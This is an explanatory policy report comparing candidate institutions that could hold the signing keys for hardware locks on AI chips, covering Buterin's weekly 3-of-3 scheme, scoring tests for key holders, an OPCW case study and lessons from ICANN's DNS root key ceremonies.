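# Who could hold the authorization keys for the world's AI chips: the candidate institutions compared

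## What a key holder would do

Training and running the largest AI models takes many specialised chips, and a few companies dominate their supply. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists TSMC for fabrication, Nvidia for design and ASML among the makers of manufacturing equipment. It also cites an estimate that, as of 2023, high-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025% of all chips. Unlike algorithms, chips are physical objects that one party can keep from another. Much thinking about AI governance therefore focuses on controlling computing power, or "compute".

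Some proposals go beyond deciding who may buy AI chips. Each large-scale chip would contain a lock that stops it from working after a set time unless an outside body authorizes it to continue. That body, called the *key holder* or signer, would authorize the chip with a digital signature made using a secret cryptographic key.

A key holder could halt much of the world's AI industry by not signing authorizations. It could fail by refusing to sign when it should (*wrongful withholding*) or by signing when it should refuse (*wrongful signing*). Nobody appears to run such a scheme yet, and the people who have proposed one have written far more about how the chips would be locked than about who would hold the keys.

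### Signatures, expiry and k-of-n rules

A digital signature uses two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. Whoever has the private key can sign a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the matching private key and that nobody has altered the message since, but they can't use the public key to forge a signature. In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes wiring the public key permanently into the chip and leaving the private key with the authorizing body, so that in his main design the chip contains no secret for a thief to extract. The holder would typically keep the private key inside a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device that signs without revealing the key, and might use it only at a scripted and witnessed "key ceremony".

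The authorization has to expire, because the key holder can't rely on a "stop" command reaching an uncooperative owner's chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) points out that the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the device and could block such a command. If the key holder declines to issue the next authorization, the chip stops when the current one expires, wherever it is and whether or not it is online. Petrie calls this a deadman's switch.

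Old signatures must also stop working. The holder can write an end date into the message, or the chip can generate a random number, called a nonce, for the holder to sign, so that the resulting licence works for only that request. The choice between these methods largely determines what kind of institution the holder has to be.

If there are several key holders, the chip needs a rule for how many must sign. Under a *k-of-n rule*, the chips run as long as k of the n holders sign, so they stop once n − k + 1 holders refuse. A 3-of-3 rule therefore gives every holder a veto over continued operation. Under a 1-of-3 rule, any single holder can keep the chips running even if the other two refuse.

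Requiring every holder's signature protects strongly against wrongful signing but leaves the system badly exposed to withholding, whether deliberate or accidental. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three holders independently has a 1% chance of missing each weekly signature because of a power cut or a botched procedure. Under a 3-of-3 rule, the chance of a year with no stoppage is 0.99 to the power of 156, or about 21%. Under a 2-of-3 rule it is about 98%, because at least two holders would have to fail in the same week to cause a stoppage.

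### One week under Buterin's proposal

Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin briefly described a 3-of-3 scheme in his essay *d/acc* of 5 January 2025. He would rather start with legal liability and turn to hardware only if liability proved too weak. In that case, he wants the ability to cut the world's available compute by roughly 90–99% for one to two years at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare.

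Under Buterin's proposal, industrial-scale AI hardware, but not consumer hardware, would contain a trusted chip that lets it keep running only if it receives signatures each week from all three of a set of "major international bodies". At least one of the three must have no military affiliation. Buterin doesn't name the bodies. He also doesn't give a detailed protocol, so the description of the week here assumes that dated signatures work in the usual way where he leaves gaps.

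1. The three bodies prepare the week's message, something like "covered chips may run until midnight on Sunday". It mentions no particular chip, owner or country.
2. Each body decides whether to sign. In a quiet week this is close to a formality, though somebody still has to do it on time.
3. Each body publishes its signature. The signatures are device-independent, meaning that the same three work in every covered chip in the world.
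4. Data-centre operators download the signatures and pass them to their machines.
5. The trusted chip checks them against the three public keys and looks at the end date. If all three are valid, the hardware runs for another week. If one is missing, it stops when the current permission expires.

Buterin adds an optional safeguard to the publishing step, in which the chip would also require a zero-knowledge proof (one that shows a claim is true without disclosing anything else) that the signatures had appeared on a blockchain, a public ledger that no single party can rewrite. Without it, the three bodies could in principle give their signatures privately to one favoured user while everyone else's machines shut down.

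If one of the three bodies sees a danger and withholds its signature, every covered chip stops by the end of the week, including those in the body's own host country. The chips restart only when all three sign. A one-year pause therefore requires at least one body to withhold its signature in each of 52 successive weeks, and a two-year pause requires 104. Each week gives anyone who wants the chips back another chance to pressure whichever body is withholding. Buterin's condition about military affiliation also depends on the 3-of-3 rule, because under a 2-of-3 rule two bodies with military ties could sign without the civilian one.

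Buterin deliberately made the design all-or-nothing. He thinks militaries are the most likely source of a disaster with superintelligent AI, and he expects any government's safety regulation to exempt its own military by default. Governments can add exemptions to a legal shutdown order one by one, but a signature that works everywhere or nowhere makes them technically difficult. He also argues that the ability to pause would do developers little harm until somebody used it, and that having to go online every week would be enough of a nuisance to discourage anyone from extending the lock to household computers.

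The 90–99% figure is a target for the whole policy, and withholding signatures can't achieve it alone. Withholding stops only the chips that contain the lock, so the cut reaches 90% only once locked chips supply 90% of the world's compute. Buterin calls the scheme a temporary stopgap because a laptop will probably be able to do in five years whatever a supercomputer can do today. According to Stocktwits' *Vitalik Buterin Pushes Back On Bernie Sanders’ Call*, he proposed it again in December 2025 in answer to US senator Bernie Sanders' demand for a moratorium on data centres.

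### Three different powers

In Buterin's design, the key holders would issue a *blanket signature*, one authorization valid for every covered chip. Other designs would give holders quite different powers, so an institution that suits one design may be a poor choice for another.

A *device-specific licence* authorizes one named chip or user. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes chips that would need such a licence from the government of the place where they are meant to operate. Aarne and Petrie think this would help when a state reports chips missing and its rivals suspect a secret data centre, because some trust would return if everyone could confirm that the missing chips get no licence. Petrie and colleagues note that it is hard to prove nobody has issued a licence, though easy to prove that one exists. Under the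 proposal in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), the issuer would refuse renewal if a chip turned up in a prohibited country or in the hands of a disallowed owner. The same power would let a government switch off the chips of a company it merely disliked, and Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that this is open to abuse.

The number of governments that must sign also matters. Petrie and colleagues mention requiring licences from any one of a set of governments, from a majority, or from all of them. If one licence is enough, owners lose the use of their chips only when every government in the set refuses, but if all must sign, any one government can shut down anyone's chips.

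Issuing licences is also far more work. In Petrie's off-switch design, each licence works for only one nonce. To calculate how long the nonces should be, he assumes a million chips with a thousand locks each and two licences per lock per day, or two billion licences a day. Buterin's three bodies would produce a total of 156 signatures a year. People can gather in a room to make that many signatures, but issuing two billion licences a day requires an automated service with keys in constant use.

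The remaining power is over the rules that the chips must follow. The British research funder ARIA commissioned a study of *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEGs, and Aarne and Petrie's report is its third part. A flexHEG device would seal an AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the chip's inputs and outputs and can enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation used to train one model. The rules are in the firmware, the device's built-in software, and every member of a set of *approvers* must sign any update that changes them.

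The approvers would likely be major states or groups of states, and the factory would load their public keys into each device during assembly. Smaller states might share one approver as a bloc, which would give them some reason to join. Each update expires after a limited time, such as three months, and a device without new firmware then locks down. To prevent a single approver from halting the world's chips by blocking the next update, a fraction of the approvers, such as a majority, could extend the existing rules.

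A single approver can veto a new rule but can't stop the machines. This protects against rules that serve one group's politics, but it also lets the most risk-tolerant approver decide how strict the rules can get. Aarne and Petrie also consider a k-of-n vote among a wider membership, perhaps with votes for large companies. They expect major states to resist it, because a coalition could write a rule that throttles the type of chip or model one country relies on.

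An approver might sign a stricter rule in public and secretly sign an extension of the old one for its own data centres. Requiring more signatures for an extension makes this harder, but with only three approvers, any two could then jointly refuse to sign and make demands of the third. Another remedy would be to keep each approver's key in a device that numbers everything it signs, so that two conflicting approvals could not exist. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research.

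Suppose a key holder receives credible evidence that a company is using 50,000 chips in a single data centre to train a model able to carry out destructive cyberattacks by itself.

The holder of a blanket key must decide only whether a situation is bad enough to justify stopping every covered chip on the planet, including those of thousands of users who have done nothing wrong. This takes very good judgement about extreme risks and the nerve to act on it, but no register of chips or file on the company. Using the key needlessly and failing to use it when necessary would both be enormous mistakes.

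A holder who issues device-specific licences can refuse the next licence for those 50,000 chips without affecting anyone else. To do that, it has to identify the chips, weigh evidence against a named company, and probably hear an appeal. The company's government will lobby it. A wrong decision does less damage to the world at large, but the holder is tempted to show favouritism every day.

An approver can't reach the company directly, and is better placed to prevent the next such case than to stop this one. It can agree with the other approvers on a rule, such as one requiring training above a certain scale to halt if the model fails an automated test of dangerous capabilities. That takes technical drafting, hard negotiation, and a test that works even when a developer tries to game it. Petrie and colleagues call designing such a test a very difficult open problem. With firmware lifetimes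 of three months, an owner who prefers the old version could also keep it until it expires.

### Who has proposed whom

Proposals for holding chip keys are easy to confuse with proposals for overseeing AI in general. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose both in one paper. In their key-holding proposal, a national regulator or treaty body would issue licences that let a chip perform a limited amount of computation. They also propose a "Global AI Oversight Council" under the G7, the OECD or the United Nations, which would set the terms for chip exports but would not sign chip authorizations. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) also proposes oversight, in the form of a treaty with an international body to monitor AI development and enforce a ban on large-scale training.

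*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), an engineering survey of twenty mechanisms, describes earlier schemes in which all parties to an arrangement must cryptographically approve a large training run before it starts. It does not propose a key holder, and it lists the selection of signatories as an open question.

| Date | Source | Proposed holder | Task | Chip keys or oversight |
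|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Buterin | Three "major international bodies", at least one non-military | Weekly blanket signature | Chip keys |
| April 2025 | Aarne and Petrie | Major states or blocs; smaller states might share an approver | Approving rule changes | Chip keys |
| April 2025 | Aarne and Petrie | The government where the chip operates | Device-specific licences | Chip keys |
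| April 2025 | Petrie and colleagues | Any one, a majority or all of a set of governments | Operating licences | Chip keys |
| 2025 | O'Gara and colleagues | Governments and AI developers | Licensing regimes for chips | Chip keys |
| August 2025 | Scher | An international treaty body | Monitoring AI development, enforcing training bans | Oversight |
| September 2025 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | A national regulator or treaty body | Licences for limited amounts of computation | Chip keys |
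| September 2025 | Al Ramiah and colleagues | A council under the G7, OECD or UN | Terms of export controls | Oversight |
| September 2025 | Petrie | Domestic regulators or countries in an international agreement | Licences for an embedded off-switch | Chip keys |
| April 2026 | Ansari | None named; surveys schemes in which all parties sign | Approving large training runs | Chip keys |

The table names only three existing organizations, the G7, the OECD and the UN, and it names them in connection with a council that would hold no keys. The entries that involve keys describe a type of body without naming one. Petrie says explicitly that how anyone would make authorization decisions is outside the scope of his paper.

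### How far the hardware exists

Ansari rates each mechanism on a four-step scale from "currently deployable" through "near-term" and "requires R&D" to "speculative". Off-switches built into the hardware are rated "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Control of training runs by several cryptographic signers is rated "speculative". Nobody has a prototype, and the open questions include how to manage the keys, how much delay the approvals would add, and what should happen when a signatory does not respond in time. A scheme like Buterin's would use both mechanisms. Ansari rates remote disablement as "requires R&D" technically and "speculative" politically, because many states would not accept anyone else having such leverage over them.

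Some of the parts already exist. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has keys installed at the factory and checks that its firmware carries a valid signature, so Nvidia has a form of signing power today. Intel sells processors with features that it can activate later by licence. Al Ramiah and colleagues, relying on earlier work by Petrie, think that firmware updates could bring licensing to existing AI chips within about a year of research, but they rate this method's resistance to tampering as low.

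The 2025 embedded off-switch is a sturdier design, but so far it exists only on paper. Petrie would place thousands of small security blocks across each chip, each controlling a simple function that the chip needs. A block starts with an allowance of zero when the power comes on. It generates a nonce, receives a licence for that nonce, checks the signature and raises its allowance. Each operation uses up one unit, and at zero the block halts its share of the chip's work. A block takes fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on a chip the size of the H100. The design needs the cooperation of leading chip designers, a flaw in the blocks could stop legitimate work, and outsiders would trust it only after examining in detail how the maker designs the chips, builds them and loads the keys. Petrie leaves approval by several independent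 parties for a later extension.

Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and others that leading firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, and that it would take another four years for enough of the chips to be in use. If that is right, work that began in October 2026 would produce wide coverage between spring 2032 and autumn 2034. The key holders would have to be in place well before then, because Petrie's design fixes the public keys in the circuitry at manufacture, and a chip made with a body's public key will depend on the matching private key for the rest of its working life.

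## Four tests for a candidate

If manufacturers fix the holders' public keys in the circuitry, a bad choice of holder will be very hard to undo, so most of the checking has to happen before the first chip is made. Assessors can't know how an institution's future officials will behave, but they can read its treaty, budgets, host-state agreement and any court rulings about it. These documents are enough to score it roughly on four tests: independence, technical competence, geographic balance and past conduct.

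### What to look up

To judge independence, the assessor first asks who appoints the head of the body, for how long, and who can remove them on what grounds. The next questions are what share of the budget comes from the largest payer and how many weeks the body could work without that money. The agreement with the host state should list the body's immunities, including whether a local court could order it to sign an authorization or the police could seize its hardware security module. Immunity from courts is little help against sanctions, because a government can forbid its banks and software companies to deal with the body. The assessor therefore also needs to know which country's banks and suppliers the body depends on.

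Competence covers two skills. The first is keeping a key, which means storing it safely, vetting staff and signing on time every week. The second is judging whether AI is dangerous, which means reading test results, weighing intelligence reports and deciding before the evidence is complete. If another body, such as a council of states, makes the decision, the holder needs only the first skill and a reliable way to tell genuine instructions from forged ones. But that body then has to pass the tests too, because the holder can't be more independent than the body that instructs it.

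An assessor has to check balance both within each body's membership and across the whole set of signers. An American institute, a Chinese institute and a Swiss foundation are each one-sided, but together they might make a reasonable set. Three bodies with worldwide membership can be a worse set than they look, because bodies that divide their costs by the United Nations scale all have the same two largest payers, the United States and China. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping one representative of each major bloc on site at chip factories at all times, and a key ceremony could follow the same rule.

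The test of past conduct is how the body responded when a powerful state wanted something it should have refused. The relevant facts are what the state threatened, how long the body held out, and what happened to the officials involved. If nobody has ever pressed the body, it has no record on this test, and that should not be counted as a good record.

| Test | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
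| Independence | One government can dismiss the head or cut off most of the money by itself | The head has a fixed term, but one state could force the head out or cripple the body financially within a year | No state could do either within a year, but the body depends on one country's courts, banks or suppliers | No state could do either within a year, and immunities and spare suppliers protect the body from any one country's courts and sanctions |
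| Competence (score each skill the job needs) | No staff, equipment or record in the skill | Related skills, but the body would have to build most of what the job needs | Similar work at lower stakes or on a smaller scale | Years of this kind of work, with outside audits |
| Balance (score the body, then the set) | One state controls it | One alliance or region supplies the members, or the US or China is missing | The US, China and most regions belong, but one bloc can take or block decisions | The US, China and most regions belong, and no bloc can take or block decisions alone |
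| Past conduct | Gave way to a powerful state on a central matter and has not resisted one since | Nobody has seriously pressed it, or it has given way at some times and resisted at others | Has resisted powerful states consistently, but never its largest payer or host state | Has resisted its largest payer or host state and gone on working |

The cut-offs are judgement calls. Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because perfect balance in a body doesn't make up for one government being able to close it.

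### How the signing rule changes what matters

The most important quality in a candidate depends on how many key holders must sign. If all of them must, a single weak holder can block an authorization that should be granted, so a candidate must above all be hard to force into refusing. Being hard to force into signing matters most when any one signature is enough, because a single weak holder can then grant an authorization that should be refused.

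Suppose a government has an independent 10% chance of pressuring each of three bodies into doing what it wants. If it wants the chips stopped, it succeeds 27% of the time under a 3-of-3 rule, 2.8% under 2-of-3 and 0.1% under 1-of-3. If all three bodies are withholding authorization and it wants the chips back on, the figures reverse, to 0.1% under 3-of-3 and 27% under 1-of-3. The low figures depend heavily on independence. If the same state funds all three bodies, and one threat would sway them all, the 0.1% chance rises to 10%.

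Forcing a refusal also takes different methods from forcing a signature. To force a refusal, a government only has to deprive the body of what it needs to sign, by cutting off its funding or arresting the people who can open the safe. Reserves, backup sites and spare staff therefore matter most where all must sign. To force a signature, the government needs somebody to act, and the obvious method is to replace whoever is refusing, so the rules on dismissal matter most where one signature is enough.

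Buterin's scheme needs holders that are hard to force in both directions, because a pause may rest on one body's refusal alone.

### Independence on paper and in practice

According to *Means of bureaucratic influence* (Bauer et al., 2024), much of the work on how states design international organizations suggests that officials with more formal autonomy have more influence. In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) compared formal and actual autonomy in 54 international institutions. He scored each institution twice on the same seven features, once from its written rules and once from a survey of senior officials and the institution's accounts. The features included whether staff draft the budget, whether member states decide by majority or need unanimity, and whether money comes from sources other than states. The two scores were almost uncorrelated (−0.05).

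Lall then compared both scores with donor governments' ratings of how well the institutions performed. An increase of one standard deviation in actual autonomy was associated with a move from the median rating to the 74th percentile, while the same increase in formal autonomy was associated with a move to only the 52nd. Lall accepts that these correlations can't fully establish causation. Officials may also overstate their own influence, and an institution that is free to set its agenda may still give in to threats. Still, a correlation that close to zero is a good reason not to score independence from a charter alone, so the scale above is based on what a state could actually do to the body.

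Lall's results on different kinds of work are more worrying for a key holder. Institutions had more actual autonomy if they did work that governments find hard to monitor, such as running field operations. They had less if they helped states reach agreements or monitored compliance, which governments can easily follow. Publishing a signature by Sunday midnight is also very easy to monitor. If Lall's pattern carries over, a body could be quite independent in its present work and much less so as a key holder. He also found more autonomy in institutions with many working partnerships outside governments, so a candidate's partnerships are worth examining too.

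### A worked example: the OPCW

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, implements the treaty that bans chemical weapons. It fits Buterin's phrase "major international bodies" and has a long, well-documented history of disputes with powerful states.

The OPCW's 193 member states meet as the Conference of the States Parties and elect 41 of them to an Executive Council. A Director-General runs the staff, including the inspectors. According to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024), the Conference can respond to serious violations by recommending collective measures or referring the matter to the UN Security Council. Holding a chip key would give the OPCW a far stronger power than any it has now.

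**Money.** OPCW's *Scale of Assessments for 2026* (2025) assigns the United States 22% of member states' contributions, China 20.2% and Russia 2.1%. The OPCW (2025) set a target of €8–9 million for its working capital fund, which covers five to six weeks of planned spending. That proved too little. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* reports that in November 2026 about €20 million of the year's contributions had not arrived, and Director-General Sabrina Dallafior told all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December.

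The US seems to owe most of the missing money. The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* quotes a weapons expert, Greg Koblentz, who told Reuters that by October the US had paid only 20% of its share. If that was still so in November, the US owed about €14 million of the missing €20 million. Neither report mentions any demand attached to the money, but a 3-of-3 scheme could still lose a signer as a side effect of one country's budget policy, even if nobody meant to stop the chips. A sensible director would protect the weekly signature from the cuts because it costs little, but the staff who make it would still need to be paid.

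**The removal of José Bustani.** Bustani, a Brazilian, was the OPCW's first Director-General. In 2000 the Conference renewed his four-year term by acclamation. On 28 February 2002 the US representative asked him to resign. Washington's published complaints included poor financial management and damage to staff morale. A US no-confidence motion failed in the Executive Council on 21 March, receiving 17 votes when it needed two-thirds of all members. The US then called for a special session of the Conference, which dismissed him with immediate effect on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. The fullest account of the case is *Judgment No. 2232* of the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, which hears employment disputes from many international bodies.

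Bustani argued that the US had threatened to withhold its contributions if he stayed. The OPCW replied that a loss of confidence in its head endangered the organization, and that the tribunal should not review a political decision. The tribunal rejected these arguments and found that the Conference had acted at the insistent request of the United States and had given extremely vague reasons. It reasoned that officials would be exposed to pressure and political change if the body that appointed them could end their terms whenever it liked. Only grave misconduct might justify early dismissal, it said, and only after a fair hearing before an impartial body. It annulled the decision and awarded Bustani, who had not asked for his job back, his lost salary plus €50,000 for moral injury.

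Bustani was dismissed 53 days after the request. In that time, a body pausing the world's chips under Buterin's scheme would have made only seven of the at least 52 weekly refusals it needed, and a more compliant successor could then have started signing. The ruling makes a repeat harder to defend in law, but it came almost fifteen months after the dismissal, too late to have saved a pause.

The next dispute, over an alleged chemical attack on the Syrian town of Douma in April 2018, is much harder to judge. An OPCW fact-finding mission concluded in March 2019 that there were reasonable grounds to believe someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, as a weapon. Leaks then exposed a disagreement among the staff. The Courage Foundation, which campaigns on the critics' side, points to an internal engineering study that cast doubt on the official account. A document circulated by the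 United Nations (2020) summarizes a former inspector's claim that by July 2018 the team had serious doubts that a chemical attack had taken place.

The OPCW investigated the leaks. The Daily Herald reported that Fernando Arias, then Director-General, called the investigation independent and external, and described two former inspectors as people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. But his own deputy led it, assisted by two outside investigators, as Melono (2020) told member states in *Opening remarks*. More importantly, it examined breaches of confidentiality, so it couldn't settle who was right about Douma. In January 2023 the OPCW's attribution team blamed the Syrian air force, which supports the original finding, though that conclusion also came from the organization's own staff.

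The OPCW handled a split among its experts over Douma so badly that it ended in leaks and a hunt for the leakers, though this doesn't show that the organization bowed to Western governments. Experts would probably also split over whether an AI system is dangerous.

The OPCW's record against Russia is better. In 2020 it confirmed traces of the nerve agent Novichok in samples from the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to 45eNord.ca's *Empoisonnement au Novitchok et attaques au sarin* (2020), while Moscow was accusing the West of politicizing the OPCW's work. Russia also withholds the part of its contribution that pays for the attribution team, a policy its foreign ministry confirmed, according to Sputnik's *Russia to Withhold Part of Contribution to OPCW That Funds US-Imposed Team* (2023). The team carried on, but Russia pays only about a tenth of what the US is supposed to pay.

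| Test | OPCW score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 1 | One payer can exhaust the reserve within a year, and in 2002 the same state got the head dismissed |
| Competence: keeping a key | 1 | It has rules and a fund for security, but no record of signing and a history of leaks |
| Competence: judging AI | 0 | Its expertise is in chemical weapons |
| Balance | 2 | Membership is nearly universal, but one bloc may be able to block Council decisions |
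| Past conduct | 1 | It gave way to its largest payer and has since resisted Russia |

The score for keeping a key also covers physical security. Demonstrators forced their way into the OPCW's headquarters in December 2021, and the organization is still paying for the improvements that followed. The balance score is the most debatable. Russia has lost every election for a Council seat since 2023. After the latest defeat, its envoy complained in TASS's *OPCW Executive Council now one-third controlled by allied bloc* that countries with shared military and political interests hold more than a third of the seats. He is not a neutral source, but if he is right about the number, those countries can block any decision of substance, which requires the votes of two-thirds of all Council members.

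On these scores, the OPCW would be a poor choice if every keyholder must sign, because a shortage of money could stop it from signing. It would be no better if one signature is enough, given how quickly its members replaced Bustani. A 2-of-3 rule, with another body deciding when to pause, would suit it better, provided the other two signers don't depend on the same funder.

### How far a record can predict

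This method's weakness is that conduct in one role may not predict conduct in another. The OPCW's firmest findings rest on chemical tests, such as those for Novichok, that other laboratories can repeat. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) makes a similar point about the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes, whereas AI capabilities offer nothing equivalent to count. An official who stood by a laboratory result might not stand by a contested forecast. People who propose models for AI governance from other fields have seldom examined the models' relevance in any detail, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

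The stakes also differ, since no government has ever pressed the OPCW with the world's AI industry at risk. The officials of 2002 have left, too. A record is therefore better evidence for rejecting a candidate than for accepting one. A body that gave way over a small matter will probably give way over a large one, but past firmness is weaker evidence when the stakes were lower and different people were in charge. Candidates could spend a trial year signing weekly messages that no chip depends on, which would show whether they can sign on time but very little about whether they could refuse.

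## What it takes to keep the keys safe and sign on time

The best-documented case of one organization keeping a signing key for the whole world is the root key of the domain name system (DNS), the directory that turns internet names into numeric addresses. The directory's answers can carry digital signatures, which let a computer tell genuine addresses from forged ones. Each signature depends on a key higher up the directory, and the chain ends at the root key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, has looked after the root key since 2010. An affiliate does the work under the name IANA.

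Keeping the internet's root key is a lot like issuing a blanket signature for AI chips. The same signatures serve everyone, they expire, and much of the internet would have trouble if no new ones were issued. But the people who keep the root key don't judge how dangerous the world is before each signing, so their record is evidence only about keeping a key.

### A root key ceremony

ICANN keeps copies of the key in hardware security modules (HSMs) at two sites, in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires modules that meet level 4 of the US government standard FIPS 140-2 or level 3 of its successor, FIPS 140-3. At level 4, the highest, a module must detect attempts to break into it from any side and respond by erasing its keys. FIPS certification covers only the module, and an attacker may find it easier to go after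 the people who can switch it on.

About four times a year, a group meets at one of the sites to sign the next quarter's keys:

1. A month or two beforehand, Verisign, the American company that maintains the top-level directory file, prepares a request containing the public keys it needs signed, as CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023) explains.
2. On the day, a ceremony administrator and an internal witness together open the safe room.
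3. Two safe controllers open the safes that hold the HSMs and the smartcards for activating them.
4. Three of the site's seven "crypto officers" unlock their deposit boxes and take out the smartcards. These officers are volunteers from several countries, and none of them may work for ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign.
5. The officers insert their cards one at a time. The HSM becomes active and signs Verisign's keys, and enough officers must stay in the room until it is off again.
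6. The staff seal the equipment in numbered tamper-evident bags and lock it away.

Everyone follows a script, cameras record the room, and external auditors attend. IANA publishes the scripts, logs and photographs. IANA (2026) reports that its auditors have found no exceptions in the controls on the root key for sixteen years in a row.

The smartcards stay in deposit boxes, and the volunteers take home only the keys to the boxes. Seven other volunteers hold shares of a recovery key, and any five of them could restore the system if the HSMs at a site failed.

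A ceremony therefore needs at least seven people in four roles. IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance of finding a full set of conspirators below one in a million, if 5% of the trusted people are dishonest and each turns dishonest independently. But four of the seven people at the ceremony are ICANN's own, and a court order or a threat against ICANN would reach all four at once. The other three are volunteers from a pool of seven, and they would also have to go along. If each volunteer has a 5% chance of being dishonest, the chance that at least three of the pool are dishonest is about one in 266.

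Even this may be too generous, because IANA's policy sets the same PIN for every smartcard and prints it, so anyone who gets hold of three cards can probably use them. The cards are kept in boxes in the building, and a government that controlled the building could drill them open. It would struggle to use the key secretly, which is mainly what the ceremony is good at preventing. That protection is valuable for a chip key holder but insufficient, because a government desperate to restart its data centres may not care whether anyone notices.

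IANA's background checks go back at least three years and cover employment, references, education and, where the law allows, credit records. Aarne and Petrie want staff in the chip supply chain checked for connections to intelligence agencies, and people who can stop the chips altogether need at least as much scrutiny.

### A jammed safe and a pandemic

On 11 February 2020, the day before a key-signing ceremony in El Segundo, staff couldn't open one of the safes. A locksmith had to drill into it, and the ceremony took place on 16 February, four days late. No internet user would have noticed, because the ceremonies take place well before the keys are needed. IANA's *DNSSEC Information* lists a ceremony on 12 August 2026 to sign keys for the quarter starting on 1 October, which leaves 50 days to fix any problem. If the world's AI chips had depended on a signer that worked weekly and had no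 second site, the same jammed safe would have stopped them.

The pandemic then kept the volunteers from travelling. On 7 April 2020 IANA changed its policy so that it could make extra signatures in advance if it had reason to doubt that later ceremonies could go ahead. At the next ceremony, on 23 April, a small group of staff produced nine months' worth of signatures instead of the usual three. Some crypto officers had posted their deposit-box keys to the staff, and they watched by video.

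This was a sensible way to keep the internet running, but a chip key holder should be very reluctant to copy it. If a body signs 39 weeks of authorizations in advance and a government seizes them, the body can't pause anything during those weeks, even if its director refuses to cooperate. Having volunteers mail their keys to the staff is also a problem, because the staff then hold the keys that were meant to restrain them.

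IANA's policy deals with the first problem by holding the extra signatures in a secure facility and an off-site store until they are within 180 days of expiring. A chip key holder would need a much shorter limit. One week of spare signatures, split between two countries so that neither half works alone, would be enough to cover a jammed safe. If somebody stole both halves, they could delay a pause by at most a week.

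### Changing the key

A key should have a limited life, partly because an attacker may have copied it without anyone knowing. The stated aim is to replace the root key every five years, according to APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026), but the first two keys each signed for about eight. Slides published by NOG.fi give the reasons for the delays. ICANN postponed the first change from 2017 to 2018 because its measurements were too noisy. The pandemic then delayed preparations for the second, and ICANN abandoned a key generated in 2023 because the HSMs had reached the end of their product life.

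The 2018 change went well. APNIC Labs (2018) noted shortly afterwards that ICANN had heard of only two internet providers with outages around the time of the switch. The second change took far longer to prepare than to carry out. IANA published the new public key in July 2024 and added it to the top-level directory in January 2025, so that computers could start trusting it before they depended on it. By July 2026, ICANN reported that more than 95% of the DNS servers sending data trusted the new key. It took over on 11 October 2026.

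Four days later ICANN announced that the change had gone to plan, though it was still assessing reports of affected systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The old key stays listed until it is revoked on 11 January 2027. Domain Brief's *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen* found isolated faults, including mail stuck on some older Ubuntu servers and a user's complaint that his ASUS router's firmware included only the old key.

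That router is the closest example here to an AI chip with its public keys fixed in the circuitry. Unlike a DNS server, such a chip can't receive a new key over the internet. Manufacturers would have to build in spare public keys from the start, and each holder would have to guard the matching private keys for years without using them. The spare private keys should be kept at a different site from the one in use, so that a single burglary couldn't take both.

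The success rate also has to be higher. If 95% of chips accept a new key, one chip in twenty stops working. A holder should therefore switch a test group first and let chips accept either key for a few months. It should also start using a spare key long before it suspects a theft, in case the spare doesn't work.

### From four signings a year to 52

IANA's volunteer system would not work for weekly signing. Suppose each of the seven crypto officers has an independent 80% chance of being free on a given day. The chance that fewer than three can come is about 0.5%. A ceremony would have too few officers about once in 54 years if there were four ceremonies a year, but in roughly one year in five if there were 52. IANA's policy also requires it to be able to hold a ceremony with 30 days' notice, which is too slow for a weekly signer because four deadlines would pass in that time.

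ICANN uses the root key only to sign Verisign's working keys, and Verisign uses those to sign the internet's directory. A chip key holder could likewise hold a full ceremony each quarter to approve a working key, which a small paid team would use every week. A stolen working key would become useless at the end of the quarter. The chips would have to check two signatures instead of one, which would add some complexity to a circuit that designers want to keep simple.

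The weekly team needs enough people to cope with holidays, illness and resignations, so every role should have at least two deputies. If signing takes two people, the holder should have at least six who can do it, living in more than one place. The second site must be able to sign by itself within a day. ICANN's two sites protect well against earthquakes and fires, but both are in the United States. A chip key holder should put its second site in another country so that one court or police force can't close both.

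The holder also needs an emergency channel. If the director decides at 3 a.m. on Sunday to withhold that day's signature, the team must be able to confirm that the instruction is genuine, and somebody must warn hospitals and others that depend on the chips. The team must also be able to tell if the director is in custody and reading from a script. A duress code word for this is easy to set up. Covering one post around the clock takes about five people, allowing for leave, or ten if two people must be awake at all times.

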